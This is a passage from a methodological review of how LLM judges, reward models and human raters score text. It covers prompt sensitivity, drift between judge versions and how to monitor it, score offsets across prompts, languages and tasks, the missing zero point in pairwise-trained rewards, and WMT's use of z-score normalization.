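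Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made still smaller edits to the instructions, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. For each version, they measured how much responses with the same score differed in estimated quality, and then how much that figure varied across versions. They accept a variation of up to 10%. Seven judges scored summaries on four criteria, and 11 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion varied by less than 10%. GPT-4o mini varied by 4% on the relevance of a summary and by 92% on its factual consistency, so checking a judge on one criterion doesn't establish its reliability on another. The measure covers how consistently a judge uses each score, but not whether its average score changed.

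The part of the instructions that matters most differs between models. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. It independently varied the detail of the criteria, the information about the usual distribution of marks, and the way the model should reach its verdict, and gave each model all 27 combinations. The detail of the criteria explained 57% of the variation in Gemini 3 Flash's error against the human marks. For GPT-5.4, the way of reaching a verdict explained 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the way of reaching a verdict explained 32% and the information about marks explained 24%. These percentages are very rough because there are 27 data points per model, and the one for GPT-5.4 could be anywhere from 8% to 60%.

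An LLM judge with a poorly chosen model and instructions can be less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. At one university, giving the average mark would have produced a typical error of 7.0 marks out of 100, while the error for combinations of model and instructions ranged from 5.8 to 10.9. That range overstates the effect of instructions alone, because the best and worst combinations used different models and the researchers picked them using the same essays on which they measured the error. The best instructions also differed between universities, which is a reason to test instructions on local essays before trusting the resulting marks.

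### When the judge changes

Developers regularly replace judges because better models appear and providers withdraw old ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a validity problem, since a score can change while the responses stay the same.

Simon Maple published a benchmark that used an LLM judge to score six models on 11 skills for AI agents. A colleague warned that a judge may favor models from its own family. In *Your benchmarks are lying to you, and your judge is to blame!*, Maple (2026) reports rerunning the whole benchmark with a second judge and then a third. Scores and rankings changed, and one model's score on one skill differed by 47 percentage points depending on the judge. That was the largest difference among the 66 combinations of model and skill, and a typical one would be smaller. But readers of the first post could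 not tell which scores depended on the judge.

Sunkavalli's judges include five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, four of them successive versions in one product line. In the table, a negative shift means the newer model gives lower scores.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (of 1,000) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) | Correlation, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
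| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 | .51, .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 | .51, .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 | .55, .56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 | .47, .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 | .50, .53 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would produce, but they have no common direction, even within one product line. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient with one update and 133 points harsher with the next. The larger shift equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so a school that switched judges this way between two years would see scores fall steeply even if its students' writing had not changed.

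Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted silent drift, in which severity changes while agreement with human scores stays the same, but the data refuted this. Weighted kappa changed in four of the five cases, and Sunkavalli could not show in any of the five that it had stayed within .02.

The refutation depends on the choice of statistic, however. The ordinary correlation moved by no more than .03 in any of the five cases, and it rose slightly when Claude Sonnet became 133 points harsher. Someone tracking only the correlation would have called all five changes silent. Kappa can also miss a shift. The older Llama model scored 30 points above the human average and the newer one scores 40 points below it. Because they are almost equally far from the human scores, kappa changes little despite a shift of 71 points.

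A simpler method is to monitor the scores themselves. In Sunkavalli's monitor, the old and new versions each score the same 20 essays three times, and a test checks whether the average difference between the paired scores is zero. In simulations that drew essays from the data, the monitor detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time and raised false alarms in about 5% of cases where nothing had changed. Detecting the 19-point shift in Claude Opus required about 100 essays.

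The standard error of the average difference explains those sizes. The differences on individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays and a standard deviation of 47, the standard error is $47/\sqrt{20}$, or about 10.5 points, so a shift of 19 points is less than two standard errors from zero. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors from zero. An evaluator can also start from the smallest shift that would affect a decision and calculate how many essays are needed to detect it.

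This monitor needs no human scores because it compares the judge's current scores only with its earlier ones. A monitor based on kappa, which does need human scores, detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays. It also doesn't show the shift's direction or its size in points, which someone correcting the scores would need.

An old version of a judge may become unavailable before anyone compares it with the new one. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, so it was not used as a judge in the English half. It is safer to score a fixed set of calibration items while the current judge is still available and keep the results for comparison.

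A provider can also change the system behind a model name without announcing it. To check for this, Sunkavalli had every judge score 12 other essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, once in between and at the end. These checks detected the loss of Claude Sonnet 4 but no change in the other judges' scores. The five shifts therefore arose between named versions. They may still reflect changes in the hosting software as well as in the models, because the study reached every judge through the same service.

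Testing only the average difference between two versions' scores can miss a change in spread. If a new version of the judge scores weak responses 50 points higher and strong ones 50 points lower, the average over a balanced set of calibration items does not change. Plotting the new scores against the old ones would reveal the change if the set covers the whole range of quality.

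## Whether a score means the same thing on different prompts and tasks

Suppose a judge scores each of a model's answers in a separate call, and the answers average 8 out of 10 on one coding prompt and 5 on another. The answers to the second prompt may be worse because that prompt is harder. The judge may apply different standards to the two prompts, for example by forgiving faults in an answer to a hard question. Or the rubrics may differ, with one asking only for working code and the other also asking for tests and documentation.

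These causes can also cancel out. If answers to a hard prompt are 3 points worse than answers to an easy one, but the judge adds 3 points to allow for the difficulty, both prompts get the same average score despite the difference in quality. Equal averages are therefore no evidence that the scores are comparable.

Datasets differ widely in how much their scores vary between prompts. In Landesberg's sample, 81% of the variance in the reference labels was between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports that this share was 26% in HelpSteer and about zero in HelpSteer2, two sets of human helpfulness ratings. In HelpSteer2, the rating of one response is therefore almost no help in predicting the rating of another response to the same prompt. Some requests are much harder than others, so response quality should differ at least somewhat between prompts. The HelpSteer2 raters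 may have adjusted their standards to each prompt, but the two datasets also differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, and the ratings alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on a rater's expectations to find out whether the answers to one prompt are worse than the answers to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. They pooled the responses to all the prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses. The share of kept responses that followed the instructions was 6 to 11 percentage points lower after the subtraction, with a drop for all six reward models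 tested. At least part of the difference in average scores between prompts was therefore a real difference in quality.

To test for shifting expectations, researchers could show all raters the same prompt and response but tell a random half that the question is unusually hard. Any gap between the two groups' scores would come from their expectations. Allowing for difficulty can be reasonable, and the PACES examiners assessed how difficult the patients were in advance so that they could take it into account. But a score that means "good for such a hard question" is on a different scale from one that means "good".

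The effect of criteria is easier to test because raters can score the same responses with two rubrics, as the judges did when Sunkavalli compared sub-scores with one overall score.

### Eight essay prompts and four essay sets

Sunkavalli's data include both prompts within one task and prompts that come with their own rubrics. The judges used one rubric to score Portuguese essays on eight prompts. Changes in a judge's severity from prompt to prompt, relative to the other judges, made up 1.0% of the variance. This is a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 1,000, compared with 64 points for the judges' general severity. A judge who averages 100 points stricter than the panel would usually be between 84 and 116 points stricter on any one of these prompts.

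This supports estimating a judge's offset on some essay prompts and applying it to others, but the figure covers only differences between judges. If all 12 judges were too strict on the same prompt, that shift would be part of the 3.5% of variance between prompts, mixed with real differences in essay quality. There were also only eight prompts, and Sunkavalli chose the essays to cover the range of human scores, which affects every percentage in the breakdown.

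Each of the four English sets had its own rubric and score range. The table shows how far some judges' average scores fell below those of the two trained human raters, as a percentage of that set's score range.

| Judge | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 27 | 32 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | 12 | 39 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 18 | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 8 | 32 | 1 |
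| Nova 2 Lite | 9 | 4 | 28 | 5 |
| Average of all 11 judges | 24 | 14 | 31 | 8 |

Llama 3.3 70B was too strict by 4% of the score range on one set and by 28% on another. That swing isn't directly comparable to the 1.0%, because most of it is common to the whole panel. The average judge's figure rose almost as much, from 8% to 31%, and Llama 3.3 70B was never more than about 4 percentage points harsher or more lenient than that average. Across all 44 combinations of judge and set, about 68% of the variation is a shift that the judges share, 20% is differences in the judges' general severity, and 12% is specific to a judge on a set. The specific part has a standard deviation of about 4% of the score range, compared with 1.6% for the Portuguese prompts. Judges therefore differ more from set to set than from prompt to prompt, but by much less than the raw swing suggests.

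The shared shift is the more serious problem for someone comparing scores across tasks. On set 7, all 11 judges scored below the human raters by at least 24% of the range. Either the judges were too strict there, or the human raters were more generous than on set 8. It's impossible to tell which from the data, because the human scores are the only reference. The sets also differ in their questions, rubrics, genres and scales all at once. A given percentage of the range doesn't represent a fixed difference in quality either, because the ranges run from 5 points on set 1 to 25 on set 8, and human raters may hardly use part of a range.

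In an exploratory comparison of the Portuguese and English corpora, judges' relative severity shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Changing the form of the rubric on the same Portuguese essays had shifted it almost as much, so the difference between the corpora may be due as much to rubrics as to language or type of essay.

### The same content in 23 languages

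Researchers can use translation to change the prompt while keeping the content of the answer fixed. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Each prompt in the benchmark had a better and a worse response. Four prompted LLM judges scored every response from 1 to 5, and four reward models gave their own numerical scores. The team had presented the central result at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*.

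The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scored languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models showed a similar pattern, with English lowest. They tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −.81. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B, gave higher scores to the same kinds of languages, and Qwen3's averages differed by as much as 1.28 points. Translation can change the quality of a text, but it seems unlikely to improve answers most in the languages with the least data.

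Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model scores one language higher than another, because both responses in a pair are in the same language. On the safety prompts, a reward model from the Skywork series ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. Zhou and colleagues set one acceptance threshold for all languages, at the median score of a held-out sample, and 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. In one case, the model ranked two answers to a loaded question about free speech correctly in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. Even among languages where pairwise accuracy exceeded 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 percentage points.

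A separate offset for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in the spread of scores, and some from particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages. These item-by-language effects made up 18.8% of the variance left after the researchers centered the scores. The offsets also require software to identify the language, and people can exploit its mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a common tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the lower English threshold to these mixed prompts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

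Model uncertainty explains at most part of the difference in scores between languages. Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores when they are unsure what good writing in a language looks like, and languages whose text was less predictable to the models did get higher scores (rank correlation .81). But within a single language, the less predictable chat responses mostly got lower scores, and language still helped to predict the score after the researchers controlled for predictability.

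### Offsets and errors that vary by domain

An offset can also depend on the criterion. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares a multimodal model's scores for videos with human ratings on 16 criteria. The model scored the videos higher than humans did on 15 of them, by 1.68 points for pacing and 1.64 for consistency, but it was close to the human ratings on simpler sensory qualities such as rhythm. If the rubric for one kind of video weights pacing heavily and the rubric for another weights rhythm heavily, this judge will give the first kind higher scores for the same quality.

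Other studies measure something related but different: how large a judge's errors are on each task. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested three judges that can read images on 14 kinds of visual task, with human scores from 1 to 5. They used conformal prediction to turn each judge's scores into intervals. They fit a prediction to half of the human-scored examples, measured how far it missed, and then made the intervals wide enough to contain the human score about 90% of the time on the other half.

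For one judge, LLaVA-Critic 7B, the average interval was 2.08 points wide for questions about the aesthetics of images and 3.50 points wide for questions about infographics. According to the paper's abstract, the intervals cover about 40% of the score range on the easier tasks and 70% on the harder ones. Those percentages apparently come from dividing the widths by five, the number of possible scores. Measured against the four-point distance from 1 to 5, the intervals cover 52% and 88% of the range, and an interval as wide as the second gives very little information about whether an answer is good. The order of the tasks by interval width was similar for all three judges.

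Kumar and colleagues emphasize that a judge can rank well on a task and still have wide intervals. LLaVA-Critic's scores had their highest correlation with human scores, .51, on questions about charts, but the intervals there were 3.08 points wide. On questions based on Wikipedia images, the correlation was .16 and the intervals were 2.38 points wide. A task with more varied human scores can have both the higher correlation and the larger errors, so this pattern doesn't require a special weakness in absolute scoring. If human scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlate with the judge's at $r$, the typical error of the best linear prediction is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With $\sigma = 1.4$ and $r = .51$ the error is 1.20, and with $\sigma = 1$ and $r = .16$ it is 0.99.

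Wide intervals also reflect noise in the human scores, since only one person had scored each answer. On a captioning benchmark with scores averaged over several people, the same judge's intervals were 0.68 points wide, though captioning may also be easier to judge. Interval widths also differ between text tasks. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) reports intervals that were often more than 3.8 points wide for reasoning, but only with the methods whose intervals most reliably contained the human score. Kumar and colleagues found that those methods produced nearly full-width intervals on their data, so much of the width may come from the method.

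*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compared LLM judges with experts in four domains. The best judge, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric, missed the experts' scores by about 13% of the range on school essays and 12.5% on open-ended biology questions. These figures give the size of the errors but not their direction, so they could come from a judge that always scored essays too high and biology answers too low, or from one with no consistent bias on either. Determining whether a 7 in one domain corresponds to a 7 in the other requires the average signed error for each task.

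### Why pairwise training leaves no common zero

Reward models produce a number for one response at a time, so their output looks like an absolute rating. Developers usually train them on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

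Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Now add to every reward an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The difference becomes

$$[r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Since $c(x)$ cancels, every probability and the training loss stay the same. This holds for any function $c$, so comparisons within prompts provide no evidence for one choice of $c$ over another, no matter how many are collected.

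Suppose two poems have rewards of 2 and 1, and so do two programs. The model gives the better answer in each pair a 73% chance of winning. Adding 5 to both programs' rewards makes them 7 and 6, and the chance is still 73%. But a filter that keeps everything above 4 would have kept nothing before the change, and now it keeps both programs and neither poem.

Statisticians set the missing zero by convention. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) write the model with positive weights, which correspond to $e^r$. Multiplying all the weights for one prompt by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted choices, so they require the weights for each prompt to sum to 1. As a result, if a prompt has only two answers and they are equally good, each gets a weight of 0.5, whether both are excellent or both are useless.

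Pairwise data fix a unit, because a reward difference of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning. But the unit measures how consistently people choose. If raters choose less consistently between poems than between programs, the same gap in quality will produce a smaller gap in reward for the poems.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts would give the prompts' scores a common zero. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores for one prompt and $c(x')$ to the scores for another changes the difference between them by $c(x) - c(x')$, which changes the predicted probabilities unless the two amounts are equal. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses this kind of data. Raters may find it easy enough to compare answers to two factual questions, but to compare a poem with a program, they would first need some idea of what they are comparing.

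Training on absolute ratings also fixes the zero point of the reward. If the loss is the squared difference between the reward and a human rating, shifting all the rewards on a prompt so that their average moves away from the average rating increases the loss. The rewards therefore mean whatever the ratings mean. If the raters scored responses to hard prompts more leniently, the reward model will learn to do the same.

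### What shared network weights can fix

The derivation allows a separate constant for each prompt, but a reward model doesn't store one. It computes all its rewards with the same network weights, and that restricts which constants it can produce. A simplified reward shows how:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot f(x,y) + v \cdot g(x).$$

Here $f$ stands for features that vary between responses to one prompt, such as correctness, and $g$ for features that all of them share, such as the topic or the language. Comparisons within prompts determine $w$. If a correct answer adds 2 to the reward on both arithmetic and history, prompts that most responses answer correctly will rightly have higher average rewards. The term with $g$ cancels in every pair, so the comparisons don't constrain $v$. Its value depends on its initial value and on side effects of learning everything else. A real network doesn't separate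 the two parts cleanly, and correctness may add more to the reward on some topics than on others.

A bonus for a language behaves like the $g$ term, since it adds nothing to the pairwise training loss. This may help explain the gaps Zhou and colleagues found in reward models. It can't fully explain them, because prompted judges had similar gaps without being trained as reward models.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that shared weights make a reward model's scores partly but usefully comparable across prompts. They took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of all responses with the highest rewards. The human ratings of the kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model. Random selection would have given 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before selection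 lowered the average human rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained only on pairs, so these models had learned real differences between prompts even though their training objective did not require it.

The six models' rewards also reflected other things. On HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly vary between prompts, 34% to 64% of the variance in rewards was between prompts. The human figure isn't necessarily right, because the raters may have adjusted their standards to each prompt. In a more informative test, the researchers replaced every HelpSteer prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. Rewards still clustered by original prompt, but the correlation between a prompt's average reward and its average human rating fell from between .40 and .58 to between −.03 and .15. Much of the clustering therefore comes from the text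 of the responses, such as their topic or style, and has little to do with how well they answer the request. The generic instruction was an unusual input for the models, which could account for some of the drop.

Small changes to a prompt can shift the rewards. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes 512 prompts that asked for a polite but firm completion of a sentence and differed only in one inserted phrase. The paper reports that each phrase led to a different reward scale under a small Skywork model. The phrases called for very different completions, so some of the difference in rewards may reflect a difference in quality.

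An unreliable zero causes the most trouble when users filter responses by a threshold. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. The HelpSteer2 responses may be better, but a user can't tell from the rewards alone how much of the increase comes from better responses and how much from a shift in the scale.

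Training can make scores somewhat more comparable across prompts. The same researchers trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings with and without a loss term that ties a prompt's average reward to its average rating. For the larger model, including the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points but slightly lowered accuracy within prompts, from 76.1% to 75.3%. Using the average ratings of the wrong prompts did not bring the same benefit, which shows that the gain depended on the rating information and not just on the extra term. *WildReward* (2026) takes a similar approach using signs of user satisfaction from real conversations, and reports that its scores separate good from bad responses across different requests better than those of conventional reward models. On HelpSteer, however, the responses its model selected had an average rating of 3.24, within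 the range of the other six models, so its advantage may be limited to data like its own.

### What equal quality across tasks could mean

All these methods assume there is a right answer to whether a poem and a program are equally good. Schools face the same problem when a university treats a mathematics grade as equal to the same grade in English. Educational researchers have argued about this for decades and have proposed several definitions of equal grades, which can give different answers.

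One definition of comparable grades is equal difficulty, which means that students of the same ability are equally likely to reach them. The usual evidence comes from students who take both subjects. If they average a 6 in English and a 5.5 in mathematics, mathematics is half a grade harder. Robert Coe applied a Rasch model to the 2004 results of more than 600,000 students in England in GCSEs, the exams that students take at about 16, treating the 34 subjects as test items. He argued that such comparisons make sense in terms of a linking construct, something that all the subjects measure, such as general academic ability.

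Critics reply that students may do worse in mathematics because they had weaker teachers or cared less about it, and that no single ability underlies physics and drama. The result can also depend on who takes the examinations, since one subject may be harder than another for boys but easier for girls. Under this definition, scores on two AI tasks would be equivalent if the same set of systems reached them equally often. If those systems write excellent programs and dull poems, the adjustment would make their average scores on the two tasks equal and hide the fact that they are worse at poetry.

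Another definition treats scores as comparable if they predict the same outcome. A grade in mathematics equals a grade in English if students with either go on to do equally well, for example at university. This suits an admissions office, but which grades count as equal can depend on the degree, because a mathematics grade may better predict success in physics and an English grade success in history. For AI, the outcome might be whether users accept an answer without changes. Equal scores on different tasks would then predict equal acceptance rates but not necessarily equal quality, since a user may accept a mediocre poem and reject a nearly perfect program because of one bug.

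The third approach is to have experts in both subjects read students' work and judge whether it shows the same standard. This stays closest to the ordinary meaning of quality and doesn't require the average student to do equally well in every subject. But few people are expert in both subjects, and even they have to compare a proof with an interpretation of a play. Written descriptions of each level help, as long as terms like "fluent" or "fully correct" mean the same thing in both subjects. A rubric that defines a 7 as "usable after minor edits" is an attempt to provide such descriptions for AI output.

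Ofqual, the regulator of examinations in England, considered all this evidence and decided to examine individual cases rather than align grades across the full range of subjects. In November 2018 it left standards unchanged for A-levels (examinations taken at about 18) in biology, chemistry, physics, French, German and Spanish. Statistical analyses suggested that these subjects were graded severely, but Ofqual also wanted evidence that severe grading was doing harm, that the people who use the grades and maintain the standards would accept a change, and that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. It concluded that there was no uniformly compelling case for change. One drawback of any realignment is that a subject's new grades no longer mean the same as its old ones.

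A year later Ofqual did decide to adjust GCSE grading in French and German, to bring them into line with Spanish. These subjects have similar aims and examinations, so an equal standard is much easier to define. The same is true when evaluators of AI systems align scores for translation into French with scores for translation into German. To align scores for poems with scores for programs, they would first have to choose a definition of an equal standard, and that choice would partly determine the result.

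## Normalizing scores within each rater

A common correction for strict and lenient raters is to compare each score with the same rater's other scores. Mean-centring subtracts the rater's average, and z-scoring also divides by the rater's standard deviation:

$$S_{\text{centred}} = S - \bar S_r, \qquad z = \frac{S - \bar S_r}{s_r}.$$

Here $\bar S_r$ and $s_r$ are the average and standard deviation of everything that rater $r$ scored. Suppose the rater's scores follow the linear model, $S = a_r q + b_r$, and ignore noise, prompts and context. If the responses this rater happened to get have an average quality of $\bar q_r$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, then

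$$S - \bar S_r = a_r(q - \bar q_r), \qquad z = \frac{q - \bar q_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Centring removes a rater's offset, and z-scoring also removes the multiplier. But the resulting scores measure each response relative to the rest of that rater's batch. Two raters' z-scores are comparable only if their batches had the same average quality and variability. A crossed design, in which every rater scores the same responses, guarantees this, and random assignment comes close when the batches are large.

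In the earlier example with four scores, the lenient rater's 9 and 7 average 8, and the strict rater's 4 and 2 average 3. Centring turns the four scores into +1, −1, +1 and −1, whatever true qualities produced them. This assumes that both raters saw equally good work, and it is correct if they did. But if the qualities were 8 and 6 on prompt E and 5 and 3 on prompt H, centring puts an answer of quality 5 above one of quality 6. If the qualities were swapped between the prompts, it makes the same mistake in favor of E.

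Z-scoring can also amplify noise, because noise is part of each rater's standard deviation. For the WMT annotator who gave every segment between 83 and 87, z-scoring makes a one-point difference count as much as another person's difference of ten or twenty points. This is right if the small differences track quality, but not if they are mostly random.

### Why WMT adopted z-scores

The WMT translation evaluations used z-scores for their official rankings for several years, and their data show what can happen when raters' batches differ. In 2016, according to *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021), the official method still had annotators rank five translations of the same sentence. A ranking doesn't show how close the best system is to a perfect translation. It also has a known bias, since a system loses more often if it is repeatedly compared with the human translation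 and wins more often against weak competitors.

Direct assessment, in which annotators score one translation at a time from 0 to 100, seemed likely to avoid both problems. WMT tried it in 2016, found that its results correlated highly with the rankings, and made it the main method in 2017. The organizers converted each annotator's scores to z-scores to allow for differences in strictness, then ranked the systems by their average z-scores.

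At first the tasks suited this method, because annotators received batches of similar quality, as z-scores require. Each batch had 100 translations and was meant to contain the same proportion from every system. The organizers wanted to collect enough judgements of each system and to make sure a harsh annotator would lower every system's scores equally. They also knew that annotators adjust their use of the scale to the quality they see, and expected this effect to average out if everyone saw every system.

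In 2019 WMT began to show annotators whole documents so that they could judge each sentence in context. The organizers pooled the documents from all the systems and drew from the pool at random until a task had up to 70 segments, not counting quality checks. There were often ten or more systems, and many documents were longer than ten segments, so a task could no longer include every system. For English to Lithuanian, the system Online-X appeared in 38 tasks, but only 17 of those included its competitor Online-A. An annotator's average score now depended partly on which systems were drawn for their tasks.

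The files from Appraise, one of the annotation tools, identified the task but not the annotator, so the calculation treated each task as the work of a different person. As a result, each mean and standard deviation was based on fewer scores, and a person who did five tasks had a separate correction for each.

### How one system changes another's score

Knowles illustrates the problem with a task of four translations:

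| Scores in the task | Average | Z-score of a 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 37.5 | +0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 62.5 | −0.39 |

A translation that the organizers had damaged as a quality check might have received the 0, and a human translation the 100. Even if the same translation received the 50 in all three tasks and the annotator was equally strict in each, the translation's z-score would change by 0.78 between the second task and the third.

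To see whether this mattered in practice, Knowles recomputed 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020, 21 based on isolated sentences and 25 on documents, as if some systems had never taken part. Removing a system leaves the raw averages of the others unchanged, but it changes the mean and standard deviation of each annotator who scored it, and therefore the z-scores of everything else those annotators scored. If z-scores corrected only for differences between annotators, the remaining systems would keep their order.

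| What was removed | Sentence rankings with a changed order (of 21) | Document rankings with a changed order (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| The lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| The highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems trading places. WMT also groups systems into clusters separated by statistically significant differences. Removing the human translations changed these clusters in 12 of the 25 document rankings but only 1 of the 21 sentence rankings.

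Removing systems also leaves less data, which could itself make a ranking unstable. Knowles therefore ran a second simulation that kept all the scores but divided those of the human translations by factors from 1.25 to 10, as if the translators had been mediocre or very bad. The document rankings again changed more often. In the 2020 English-to-German ranking, a system called AFRL started slightly but not significantly ahead of one called PROMT. Dividing the human scores by 1.25 or 1.5 put AFRL significantly ahead, and dividing them by 2 put PROMT significantly ahead, although neither system's raw scores had changed. This is one of the more dramatic cases, from a year when that language pair had several human translations and relatively few judgements per system. But in Chinese to English, which had nearly twice as many judgements per system, the winner, VolcTrans, also lost its significant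 lead as the human scores fell.

The simulations show that the z-score rankings depended on which systems shared a task, but not that raw averages would have been more accurate. A system's raw average is too low if more of its documents went to harsh annotators, and removing a competitor doesn't reveal this error. Both kinds of average were also less accurate because WMT had not scored all systems on the same documents, some of which were hard for nearly every system.

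Knowles suggests having all annotators complete one common task. The organizers could compute each person's mean and standard deviation on that task and use them to normalize the person's other scores. This meets the assumption behind z-scores because everyone's parameters come from the same material. WMT's 2022 calibration sets follow the same idea. The method works only if annotators keep using the scale as they did on the common task. A simpler first step would be to score every system on the same documents, which deals with differences in document difficulty but not in annotator severity.

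### What WMT does now

By 2025 the official ranking no longer used z-scores. For 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, annotators marked the errors in a translation as minor or major, then scored it from 0 to 100. A system's official score was the plain average of its segment scores (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The significance test compares systems segment by segment, so segments that are hard for everyone have less influence on it. Every annotator also completed one fixed control task, so researchers can model how strict and reliable each person is, but the official average does not adjust for these differences.

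For the other two pairs, Korean and Chinese, annotators marked errors instead of giving an overall number, and a formula computed the score from those errors. WMT (2025) set the penalties at 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. This removes differences in how people use a slider, though a strict annotator can still mark more errors or call more of them major.

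Plain averages keep information that z-scores discard. The best system averaged 94.2 for English to Serbian and 9.8 for English to Maasai, where the translations were largely unusable. After z-scoring within each language, both scores would be above average. Kocmi and colleagues warn that scores from different languages are not directly comparable, because the systems, annotators and source texts differ, but a gap of 84 points is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

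The drawback is that annotators' severity stays in the scores. This doesn't affect the rankings for English to Czech and Czech to German, where one person did all the scoring. But English to Japanese had 40 annotators, and a system whose translations went to the stricter ones would be at a disadvantage. Pairs of those annotators correlated at only 0.28 on the control task, so shifting or rescaling each annotator's scores would still leave much of their disagreement.

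In 2025, WMT still normalized the automatic metrics it used to choose systems for human evaluation. It treated each metric much like a rater, subtracting the metric's median score and dividing by the distance from its 25th percentile to its maximum. Suppose a metric gives five systems 10, 70, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 80 and the distance is 20, so the systems get −3.5, −0.5, 0, +0.25 and +0.5. If the worst system had scored 50 instead of 10, the other four results would stay the same, but every z-score would change. The metrics for a language pair all score the same systems on the same texts, so this normalization doesn't depend on the batches being alike.

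WMT (2026) planned contrastive human evaluation for 2026, in which annotators see several systems' translations of the same document together. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building reference translations, reports that the released data from that evaluation contain 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems.

The protocol comes from *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on English-to-Japanese translations from ten sources, one of them human. Annotators scored in steps of 5 points, with a written description for each part of the scale. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means the translation needs light proofreading. Each annotator saw every system's translation of a document, spread over several screens, so the annotator's severity affected all the systems alike and simple averages were enough to rank them.

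Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. Zouhar and colleagues also found a very small but consistent bias when a stronger system was on the screen. The format seems to affect absolute scores more. All ten systems scored higher when annotators saw two translations at a time instead of one, by 6.8 points on average, although the order of the systems changed little. An average of 80 in one format is therefore not equivalent to an average of 80 in the other.

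### Reviewers with three papers

WMT annotators score dozens or hundreds of segments, but a conference reviewer typically gets between one and six papers, according to *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*. With so few scores, a reviewer's average depends more on which papers they got than on how strict they are.

For a reviewer with $n$ papers, a little algebra shows what centring does:

$$S_i - \bar S = \frac{n-1}{n}\left(S_i - \bar S_{\text{others}}\right).$$

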